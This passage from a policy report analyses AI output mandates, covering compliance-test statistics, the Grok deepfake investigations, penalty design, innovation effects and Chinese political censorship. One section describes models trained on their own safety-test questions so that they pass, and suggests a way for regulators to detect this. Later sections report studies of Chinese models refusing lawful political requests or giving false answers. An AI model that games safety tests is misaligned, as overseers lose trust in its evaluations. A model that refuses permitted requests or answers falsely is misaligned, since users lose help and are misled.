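The test separates good models from bad ones well enough, but for models close to the standard the result is largely luck. A 93 percent model, two points short of the standard, still passes about one time in ten, and a model that exactly meets the standard fails more than four times in ten. If a company could draw a new sample after each failure, the 93 percent model would have a 42 percent chance of passing at least once in five tries. Officials should therefore ask to see every result, including the failures.

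A larger sample mostly solves this problem. With 3,000 questions, the 93 percent model would pass less than once in 10,000 tests. China's separate test of whether outputs are free of the listed risks uses at least 1,000 questions and has a pass mark of 90 percent. A model whose true rate is 88 percent would pass it about 3 percent of the time.

Sampling is a bigger problem under a duty of result, where even rare failures are violations. When a tester finds no failures in *n* attempts, a common rule of thumb puts the true failure rate below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence. A perfect score on 300 questions therefore shows only that the model fails less than about 1 percent of the time. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, a tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Testing on that scale is feasible when software can recognise the violation, such as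 a fake nude, but not when people have to read every answer.

### Practising on known questions

The calculation assumes that the model has not seen the questions, but Chinese developers write their own question banks and may train their models on them. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) calls for monthly updates to the banks but sets no minimum number of new questions.

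Suppose a developer's model refuses 99 percent of the questions it was trained on but only 85 percent of unfamiliar ones. If the developer replaces a tenth of the question bank each month, the model will score about 97.6 percent and comfortably pass. It would almost certainly fail a test of 300 questions that officials wrote themselves.

The marking has a similar weakness. The standard calls for companies to use classifiers to clean training data and to assess the model's answers. If a company uses the same classifier for both jobs, a type of harmful text that it cannot recognise may enter the training data and then go undetected in the test.

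Regulators can avoid both problems by keeping their questions secret and testing the product as ordinary users see it. Ofcom announced something similar in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Its researchers would examine X and Grok over two months using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. A regulator can also compare a company's score on the company's own questions with its score on the regulator's. A gap as wide as 99 to 85 would suggest that the company had trained for the test.

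### Scoring flattery and opinions

A tester needs to know what counts as a bad answer. New York's S9051B defines 14 terms, including "person" and "minor", but not "flattery", "sycophancy" or "personal opinions". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that such broad or undefined categories could complicate enforcement.

Suppose two trained inspectors read the same 1,000 answers and each marks 100 as flattery, but only 50 answers are marked by both. They give the same verdict on 90 percent of the answers, but they would agree on about 82 percent if each had picked 100 at random, because most answers would go unmarked. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Each inspector would penalise the company for 100 answers, half of which the other would allow.

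"Personal opinions" are easier to score because the law covers outputs "framed as" the chatbot's own. "I loved that novel" would count, while "That novel is superb" might not. Inspectors could probably agree on how to apply this rule, but a company could comply by rewording its answers without changing much of what the child hears.

The attorney general can write regulations to enforce the law and could use them to narrow its terms. A rule on flattery might apply only when a chatbot calls a school essay excellent after a panel of teachers has graded it poor. Inspectors could test for that consistently, but the rule would miss most other kinds of flattery. The ban on putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails is harder to test from outside because it depends on how the company designed the model, so the state would probably need the company's internal documents.

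Officials also have to find the bad answers. They cannot read children's private conversations, so the law requires the attorney general to run a website for complaints. Parents may complain about a chatbot that discusses suicide, but a child who enjoys a chatbot's flattery probably won't report it. Test accounts are a better source of evidence, and New York's law makes them easy to use. It protects every user whom the operator has not established to be an adult, so an investigator in New York can open an account without posing as a child, decline the age check and see whether the forbidden features appear.

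### What counts as one violation

New York's law leaves open whether $25,000 violations are counted by feature or by output. A court could also count them by user, because the law forbids providing unsafe features to "a covered user".

Suppose a chatbot with one forbidden feature gives 100 forbidden answers to each of 10,000 minors over a year, and the company has annual sales of $2 billion. The table compares New York's possible maximum penalties with penalties set in two other ways.

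| Basis of the penalty | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature | 1 × $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Each user | 10,000 × $25,000 | $250 million |
| Each output | 1,000,000 × $25,000 | $25 billion |
| Each day, as in New York's earlier companion law | 365 × $15,000 | About $5.5 million |
| 7% of turnover, as in the EU ban | 7% × $2 billion | $140 million |

The highest figure under New York's law, $25 billion, is a million times the lowest. The lowest would matter little to a large company, and the highest is more than twelve times this company's annual sales. A court would be unlikely to impose that much, since the law sets only a maximum and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. Counting by user gives the most sensible result here, because the penalty grows with the number of children affected but not with how much each child chats.

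The ambiguity may help the state, because a company that cannot rule out a ruinous penalty has a strong reason to settle, even if it thinks it would win. The bill's sponsor told legislators that the maximum penalty would be subject to settlement negotiations in many cases, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings. But a company can only guess what a settlement would cost, which makes it hard to decide how much to spend on safeguards.

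JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes an AI companion law that counts violations by the day. This gives a company a reason to fix a problem quickly, but it ignores how many people the problem harms. A cap based on turnover avoids disputes over how to count violations, but the regulator still has to choose a fine within the cap, and a company that made a million fake nudes faces the same maximum as one with equal turnover that made a thousand.

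### The investigations after Grok

The Grok episode of January 2026 presented regulators with millions of public images and a well-known company. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). On 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop Grok's account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept the investigation open (Ofcom, 2026).

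In February, Ofcom determined that it had no jurisdiction over xAI, the company that makes Grok. The Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the internet or produces pornography, so many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. The investigation therefore concerns how the social network X handled Grok on its platform. X's January restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, which are also hard for the investigation to cover.

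Ofcom narrowed the investigation on 14 October. It had identified that some accounts without a completed age check could still see pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom dropped that part without making a finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The part about illegal content, which includes intimate images, was still open, and Ofcom had not issued the provisional notice required before a fine.

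The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the outcome as a future event.

| Regulator | What it did in 2026 | Result |
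|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation on 12 January | No provisional finding by 14 October |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation on 26 January | No outcome by 3 December |
| UK Information Commissioner | Opened a parallel investigation by February | No announced outcome |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Opened an inquiry into the images in February | No announced outcome |
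| Canadian privacy commissioner | Investigated the images under privacy law | Found a violation on 11 June |

The Canadian commissioner also said the company's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). But Canada's federal privacy law does not let the commissioner impose fines. Eleven months after the images spread, none of these five regulators had fined X or xAI over them.

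Part of the delay comes from the rights of the accused. Before the Commission can fine a company, it has to gather evidence, issue preliminary findings, let the company see the file and consider the company's reply. In April 2024, it opened a case that covers scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and it issued preliminary findings only on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At the same pace, it would issue preliminary findings about Grok in late summer 2028, when X would probably have already replaced the model several times.

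The EU's new ban may make such cases faster. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has to show that X handled a broad category of risk badly. To check for a violation of the ban, an investigator can give an image generator an ordinary prompt and see whether it undresses someone. The company could still argue that its safeguards were adequate, but that would be hard if a simple prompt got past them. The ban does not cover the January images, because it began to apply only in December.

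### Whether pressure and fines change conduct

X changed its products several times after regulators intervened, long before any of them could fine it over Grok. The January restrictions and the October repair were two of these changes. X also suspended training models on information that Grok Bot, an AI agent, had gathered about other people, after the Irish Data Protection Commission asked it to stop, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

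Regulators can therefore get specific faults fixed quickly, which protects people who would otherwise be harmed later. These fixes do much less to deter violations. If a company expects no penalty beyond having to repair a fault once a regulator notices it, the company loses little by waiting.

The evidence on fines is mixed. In late 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X. This was partly because it considered the blue checkmarks on X accounts deceptive. In July 2026, the EU accepted X's proposals for ending the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). But X is still trying to have the case annulled in court. A pornography provider also introduced age checks as Ofcom was fining it £730,000 for lacking them and for ignoring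 a request for information, according to Ofcom (2026).

Privacy law has produced much larger fines, and companies have sometimes responded by changing the legal basis for a practice while continuing it. In January 2023, the Irish commission fined Meta €390 million for targeting advertisements on Facebook and Instagram without a valid legal basis. Meta first claimed a different legal basis, then later that year began asking European users to either accept targeted advertising or pay for a subscription. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta another €200 million over that choice, under a competition law for large platforms. The fines changed what Meta offered its users, but targeted advertising remained its main business.

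AI companies might respond to fines differently from Meta. Most could block fake nudes, which are a small part of their business, without giving up their main product. Engagement matters more to a companion chatbot's business, so a fine for flattery or emotional appeals is more likely to lead to the kind of legal manoeuvring that followed Meta's fine.

### The new authorities in the EU and China's record

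National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the EU ban. The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the deadline. The European Commission's announcement of the ban does not list the countries that still lack an authority. According to the announcement, anyone, including people in those countries, can enforce the ban directly in court. People can also use an online complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises. But many victims never sue, so lawsuits are a poor substitute for inspections.

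The ban had applied for only three days by 5 December, so it has no enforcement record yet. The Commission gained powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company merely for refusing to provide information. That last power matters because companies hold much of the evidence about safeguards.

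China has enforced its rules for longer, but outsiders can learn little from its record. In June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China said that in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal content. The campaign's targets included "one-click undressing" tools and services that had not completed the required filing.

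Those totals suggest that officials pursue products outside the approval system, but they do not show how often officials penalise an approved company whose model gives bad answers. Failed tests are also hard for outsiders to observe, because they bring no public penalty. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write in a preface to their English version of the standard that it is "unclear how enforceable" the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and rapid changes to models.

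### Providers abroad

Most output mandates formally apply to foreign companies. New York's attorney general can sue a person "within or outside the state" if the user was in New York. The EU's powers over general-purpose models depend on where a company offers its model, not where it is headquartered.

Collecting a fine depends mainly on where the company keeps its assets. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can obtain a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. Otherwise, it has to identify the owners and find their assets, and a foreign court may still not recognise the British judgment. According to Griffiths, some providers have organised themselves to make this harder, for instance by incorporating in places that publish little about who runs a company.

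Most of Ofcom's early cases involved small foreign services, and Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more often, so the £7 million in unpaid fines is a poor guide to what would happen with OpenAI or Google. It is a better guide to what would happen with dedicated nudification apps, because a small company abroad can run one. Fines may therefore work worst against these apps, which are the products the EU most clearly wants to eliminate.

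Large companies can resist in other ways. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's challenge to the €120 million fine in the EU's General Court. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a sovereign right to make laws protecting its citizens and a "solid case". Vergnolle describes intense American pressure on European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less. It is impossible to tell whether this pressure has slowed the Grok investigation, but a regulator may hesitate to fine an American company if a trade dispute could follow.

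### Downloaded models

With an open-weight model, one company can train the model and another can offer it to the public. American companies often build products on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for its customer-service chatbot.

A product built on a foreign model is still subject to the law. If an American company built a homework chatbot on Qwen, New York would treat that company as the operator, and the attorney general could fine it without pursuing Alibaba in China. The company could add filters, turn off memory and retrain the model to flatter less. It would have less control over the training data and might know little about how Alibaba trained the model, but it could have chosen a different model.

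Enforcement becomes much harder when people run a model on their own computers. There is no service operator for a regulator to fine, and no company has logs of what users made. The police may be able to prosecute a user who makes an illegal picture, but they usually have to learn about the picture first. The original developer may be abroad and may have released the model with reasonable safeguards that somebody else removed.

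Mandates can still reduce the number of victims by keeping easy-to-use tools off the market, because some people who would type a request into an app will not install a model and remove its safeguards.

### App stores, payment firms and hosts

Supporters of mandates argue, reasonably, that regulators can deal with small foreign providers by putting pressure on the companies those providers depend on. An app with an unknown owner and no assets in Europe still needs a way to reach users and take their money. Apple, Google and the large payment firms provide these services, and they are easier to penalise because they have known addresses, assets and lawyers.

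*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned Google Search, Meta and two app stores on the ban's first day. An app store can remove hundreds of apps without a separate lawsuit against each developer.

Hosts of downloadable models are vulnerable to similar pressure. In May 2025, Civitai, a website where people share image models, banned models designed to depict real people, citing payment processors' demands and new laws. People who had already downloaded those models could keep them, but new users would have a harder time finding them.

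In the UK, a court can order payment firms and advertisers to stop serving a website, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom has to apply for such an order and show that the website is still breaking the law, and the court may grant it only where this is proportionate to prevent significant harm. Griffiths describes several gaps:

- A provider that blocks British users can avoid an order and later make its website available again.
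- Ofcom cannot obtain an order merely because a provider refuses to pay a fine.
- Even a temporary order requires almost as much evidence as a permanent one.
- A blocked website can reappear at a new address, and the law does not clearly say when an existing order can be extended to cover it.

Ofcom has suggested changes that would close these gaps. If it could block a website over an unpaid fine, even a company with no British assets might still pay to keep its British customers.

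Pressure on intermediaries can harm lawful businesses, because a payment firm or app store earns little from any one app and may remove a lawful one rather than investigate it. The developer of a medical-imaging app or a virtual fitting room could lose its customers without a regulator deciding that it had broken the law. Requiring intermediaries to give reasons and offer an appeal would reduce that risk, but it would also give the makers of nudification apps more time to move elsewhere.

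## Effects on innovation and competition

Opponents argue that output mandates make AI products more expensive to build and offer, leaving people with fewer products from fewer companies. On this view, the fixed costs of compliance are hardest for small companies to cover, broad definitions include harmless tools, and separate rules in each state raise costs further. Companies then keep products out of the strictest markets. Large companies may welcome the rules because smaller rivals find them harder to afford.

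### Fixed costs and small companies

Many compliance costs are the same whether a company has a thousand users or 100 million. Under China's standard, for example, every company has to prepare its own test questions and keep them up to date. Suppose this work costs $500,000 a year. A start-up with revenue of $2 million would spend a quarter of it on this work, while a company with revenue of $2 billion would spend 0.025 percent. Tying fines to revenue makes penalties smaller for small companies but does not lower their compliance costs.

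A small company's compliance costs also depend on how much of the work others have done. A start-up that rents a model from a large developer gets one already trained to refuse some requests, and can download a free classifier. It still has to pay for age checks, legal advice and tests of its own product.

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of government approval much more easily than start-ups can. Lyons also expects licensing to make products more alike, since every company has to design for the same requirements.

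Lyons was writing about a reported federal plan to vet models before release, so his argument applies most directly to China's system. New York's law lets a company launch without permission and punishes it later if it breaks the rules. That avoids the delay of vetting, but a start-up may still struggle to raise money if investors cannot estimate its possible penalties.

### Harmless tools under broad definitions

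The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, opposed an earlier version of S9051B. Its *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* lists tools that the bill would cover despite having little to do with companion chatbots, including homework tutors, language-learning apps, accessibility tools and coding assistants. A tutor that told a child "I think you did a great job on that answer" would be giving a personal opinion. The limit on memory could stop a reading app from using information from a week earlier, such as a pupil's dyslexia. The council expects pupils from poorer families to lose most, because some of them use AI in place of a private tutor.

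Some of these objections apply less strongly to the signed law. The council complained that the bill would stop chatbots from using the word "I", but the list of twelve features in the final text has no separate entry for pronouns. The exemption for single-purpose tools may cover a coding assistant, though probably not a tutor that teaches several subjects.

The council's claim that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools is exaggerated. A child can still learn fractions from a tutor that doesn't offer opinions or remember last week's lesson, though such a tutor is less pleasant to use. The council also gives no estimate of what compliance would cost or how many products would disappear.

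Its most practical complaint is that a company acting in good faith would have no chance to correct a mistake before facing a $25,000 penalty. A grace period would help small companies that misread a vague rule, but it would also let careless ones put off complying until the state caught them. Legislators could limit the grace period to the vague rules, such as the one on flattery, and exclude sexual content and encouragement of suicide.

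### Why large companies might want regulation

Lyons notes that in 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme. Lyons does not doubt that Altman is sincere about safety, but quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition." A more concrete example comes from China, where DeepSeek, Baidu and other large developers helped draft the standard that newcomers now have to meet.

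A company's reasons for supporting a rule are a poor guide to the rule's effects. For example, Anthropic's proposal for federal testing would exempt small developers, so it would do little to keep start-ups out. Large companies also disagree about mandates, and xAI is trying to have Minnesota's struck down.

### The federal case against state laws

A company that offers one chatbot across the United States has to follow every state's rules. In his executive order of 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump calls for one "minimally burdensome" national standard and argues that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups."

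Complying with 50 state laws does not cost 50 times as much as complying with one, because when rules differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. For example, switching off memory for everyone who has not passed an age check would meet much of what both New York and California require. Costs add up when states require different work, such as an independent audit in California and an approved method of age assurance in New York. Lawyers also have to study every definition, and the Business Council found three different ones for chatbots and companions in New York's laws and bills alone.

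The cost of differing rules is a reason to have a single national rule, but it doesn't settle whether that rule should be "minimally burdensome" or as strict as New York's.

Because an executive order cannot cancel a state law, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money, from a pool that the legal publication Lawfare puts at over $21 billion. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

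Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and a few other subjects. The exception applies only to the proposed law, so it does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. The White House has said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, in August the Justice Department backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which protects children as well as adults.

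White House pressure on state legislators produced early results. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee's bill on the most advanced models was gutted after the White House intervened, and that Missouri risked losing $900 million in broadband funding over a bill on AI liability. The administration let bills on companion chatbots go ahead. Two formal measures, the Commerce Department's list and funding notice, were due by 11 March 2026, but the law firm Proskauer found after that date that neither was public.

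The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado on 24 April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado's law concerns discrimination by AI systems and is not an output mandate like New York's. Prentzel (2026) quotes the department's claim that the law will "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups," but its legal case rests on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. xAI made the separate argument that Colorado's law burdens commerce between states, so the government has not yet had to prove what differing laws cost.

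Congress has not settled the matter either. In March, the White House urged it to override state AI laws, which pleased technology companies and venture capitalists but angered state lawmakers (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules*, 2026). In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a three-year override (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fortune reported that leading members of both parties had directed "withering criticism" at a bipartisan House draft.

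In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced models, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state laws. Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place. For now, companies have to comply with each state's laws separately.

### European apps after the GDPR

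Outside China, output mandates are too new for their market effects to be known. The nearest well-studied precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has restricted the use of personal data since May 2018. Violations carry fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps rose from 2.1 million to 2.8 million by late 2017, then fell by almost a million by the end of 2018. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 percent.

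The apps that left had few users, so their loss probably mattered little, but the loss of apps that never appeared mattered more. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, a costly law would deter only the ones that hardly anyone wanted, and the number of hits would stay about the same. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the app market to estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps, without counting any gain in privacy.

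In an October 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already built. The survey covered only developers who were still in the market after the change, so it may understate the damage.

The GDPR protects Europeans wherever a developer is based, so Janßen and colleagues had few unaffected apps for comparison and relied mainly on timing, which is an important weakness. Entry fell by about half in Apple's store as well, so a change in Google's own policies is an unlikely cause. But entry began to fall before the law applied. Developers may have been preparing for it, or the app market may have been slowing anyway.

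### Investment after the GDPR

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, has a better comparison group because it covers young technology companies both inside and outside Europe. It found that European companies received fewer and smaller investments after May 2018 than companies elsewhere. The effect was strongest for newer companies and for those that work with data or sell to consumers, and a consumer chatbot start-up fits all of these descriptions.

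Estimates of the fall vary. A press release on PR Newswire gives 26.1 percent fewer deals a month and 33.8 percent less money per deal, while the trade publication AdExchanger, citing the published study, reports a 36 percent fall in investment. These figures are relative to other countries. If Europe went from 100 deals to 90 while the United States went from 100 to 120, the relative fall would be 25 percent, even though Europe lost only 10 percent of its deals.

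The method can also overstate the worldwide loss. If an investor moves a deal from Berlin to Boston, the European count falls and the American count rises, but the worldwide total stays the same. The study covers only the short run. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) disclosed in their working paper that Wagman had financial support from the organisation Data Catalyst.

### How AI output rules differ from the GDPR

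Some output mandates should do less damage than the GDPR, which limited how apps earn money. In the German survey, 38 percent of ad-funded developers reported lower revenue. New York's restrictions on companion chatbots could have a similar effect, but a ban on fake nudes would cost a general image generator little.

Thousands of apps can share the safeguards of one underlying model, whereas under the GDPR each developer had to bring its own handling of personal data into compliance. Safety mandates are also meant to remove some AI products, such as nudification tools. A study that counted every closed app as a loss would not distinguish the removal of these tools from the closure of a homework tutor.

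Legal uncertainty may lead developers to withdraw small apps. One German developer reported removing several "in order to minimize the risk", because the legal situation was unclear. The developer of a small image app in Europe faces similar uncertainty until the Commission finishes its guidelines on what makes a safeguard adequate.

### Withdrawn AI products

xAI's change to Grok's image tools in Minnesota is the clearest case of a company restricting a product because of an output mandate. Minnesota's law has no defence for careful companies, so the case is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a duty to use reasonable safeguards. Lyons writes that heavy European regulation of technology has delayed product launches, but he gives no figures.

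In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models after the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the company cut off all users because it could not check nationality in real time. The order was not an output mandate, but a small company that cannot afford reliable age checks might respond similarly to New York's law, by offering everyone the restricted version or leaving the state.

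The bankruptcy of Character.AI, the best-known company to fail in the AI companion market, is weak evidence against mandates. The company went bankrupt before New York's governor signed S9051B and after years of lawsuits over harm to children. In the bankruptcy case, attorneys general raised serious concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices, according to WisBusiness' *Dept. of Justice* (2026). No published account links the failure to the cost of complying with an output mandate.

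### China's developers

Strict rules do not prevent a country from having a strong AI industry. China has the strictest output rules of any major AI producer, but Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, and many American companies build on them. In the summer of 2026, for example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published the weights.

These mandates may still slow innovation in China. The country has many engineers, a huge home market and a government that supports the industry, and its companies might have done even better under looser rules. The approval process covers services offered to the public in China, so it may matter less for model weights that foreign companies download. Chinese regulators can also block foreign chatbots, which shields local companies from competition. No one can tell from the success of DeepSeek or Moonshot how many small Chinese companies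 gave up before launching anything. Research on the GDPR suggests that the loss of these products could be the largest harm.

### A model of who pays for safety

A rule can also change how companies in the same supply chain divide the work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled two companies that are partners, not rivals. One makes a general-purpose model. The other adapts it into an application, such as software that summarises doctors' notes. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product:

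**model maker's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²**

**application company's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²**

Here β₀ is the safety of the model, β₁ is the safety of the finished product, r is the revenue from each point of safety, and δ is the model maker's share of that revenue. The constants c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety, and each point a company adds costs more than the last.

The figures below adapt an example from the paper. Each point of safety brings in $1 million, the companies split revenue equally, and adding x points costs a company x² × $10,000.

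| Minimum safety required | Points added by model maker | Points added by application company | Safety of product | Model maker's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| 49 for the product only | 0 | 49 | 49 | $24.5 million | $0.49 million |
| 50 for the model, 100 for the product | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25 million | $25 million |
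| 75 for the model, 150 for the product | 75 | 75 | 150 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |

Without a rule, each company adds too little safety because it pays the full cost of each extra point but gets only half the resulting revenue. Under the weak rule in the second row, the application company must reach 49 points whatever the model maker does, so the model maker can stop spending on safety. It saves $6.25 million and loses only $500,000 in revenue. The product becomes slightly less safe than without the rule, and the application company loses nearly all its profit to the model maker. The application company still complies because it would otherwise make no profit.

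In the third row, the rule covers both companies. Each can invest knowing that the other must too, so both earn more profit, and the product is much safer. They could not have relied on a promise, because the application company moves last and would gain by cutting its own effort. This gives companies a reason, besides keeping rivals out, to ask for regulation.

Stricter requirements eventually eliminate the gain in profit, as the last row shows. If they rose above 100 and 200 points, the companies would lose money and never launch the product.

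Laufer and colleagues prove that, unless one of the two companies takes all the revenue, some weak rule on the application company alone will backfire, and that some slightly stricter pair of rules will benefit both companies. But in their basic model, a rule on the application company cannot backfire if it demands at least as much safety as the companies would have chosen without it.

The model's main assumption is that customers pay more for a safer product. That is plausible for medical software but much less so for a companion app whose users like being flattered, where a stricter rule would probably reduce profits. The model also leaves out competing application companies. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

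The Business Council objected that New York's bill would make model developers and cloud providers liable for services they do not control. The objection is fair for cloud providers, which only rent out computers. But if the law exempted model developers as well, they could leave more of the safety work to the small companies the council wants to protect.

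## Whether mandates spread to lawful and political speech

A filter that blocks bomb-making instructions works much like one that blocks criticism of a president. Opponents of output mandates therefore fear that a state able to punish companies for dangerous outputs will use the same power against opinions. China's mandate already covers both dangerous outputs and political opinions. In the United States, officials have pressured AI companies over political answers, but so far through purchasing rules and consumer law rather than output mandates.

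### Political categories in China's standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China put violence, obscenity and pornography in one entry of the standard's first group of risks. Other entries cover inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining social stability. The last entry covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit. Three of the other four groups also end with a catch-all, so the list is open-ended.

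The recommended keyword list gives most weight to the first group. It should have at least 200 keywords for each risk in that group and at least 100 for each form of discrimination, with no minimum for privacy or reputation.

China's limit on false refusals protects political discussion less than it seems to. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", but the answers must avoid the 31 risks, and the standard calls for them to fit "mainstream perception". Refusing to discuss the political system counts against a model, and criticising it may too, so the safest answer is the official account.

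Specialised models are instead pushed towards refusing political questions. The developer of a cooking assistant, for example, may leave questions about the political system out of the bank of questions the model should answer, but should then add them to the bank of questions it should refuse.

China's Interim Measures covered political content from the start, in 2023, so they are not an example of a narrow mandate that grew. They extended the censorship that already applied to the internet. China's experience does show that one set of safeguards can serve both safety and political censorship. In 2025, the internet regulator reported that companies had become better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content" (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). The system also covers a large market, with 611 generative AI services registered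 with the regulator by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

### Refusals and false answers about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

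When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 3 percent. Models refused less often in English, but the language made much less difference than whether the model was Chinese or American. This suggests that Chinese-language training text does not fully explain the refusals.

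Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models that Pan and Xu checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Unlike a refusal, a false answer may leave users unaware that they need to look elsewhere.

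Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models on 30 less sensitive questions. If the Chinese models were less capable or built for different customers, they should have done badly on those questions too. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, although ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. Most of the models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the difference.

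In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a more precise method. They wrote 216 lawful, nonviolent political requests, such as asking for help with a petition on pension reform. They then changed only the place names in each request, so that it concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. They gave the requests in English to four Chinese and four American models.

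| Setting of the request | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

General caution cannot explain these gaps, because the requests differed only in place. In one case, the Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels.

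The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people (60 percent) than requests that only expressed a view (33 percent). This held even for campaigns in support of the government, where the figures were 54 and 24 percent. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism.

The models still refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When asked to classify requests, three of the four Chinese models labelled such criticism correctly 95 percent of the time, so confusing criticism with organising does not fully explain the refusals. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make models refuse too much because a forbidden answer is riskier for them than an unnecessary refusal, but their experiment could not establish the reason.

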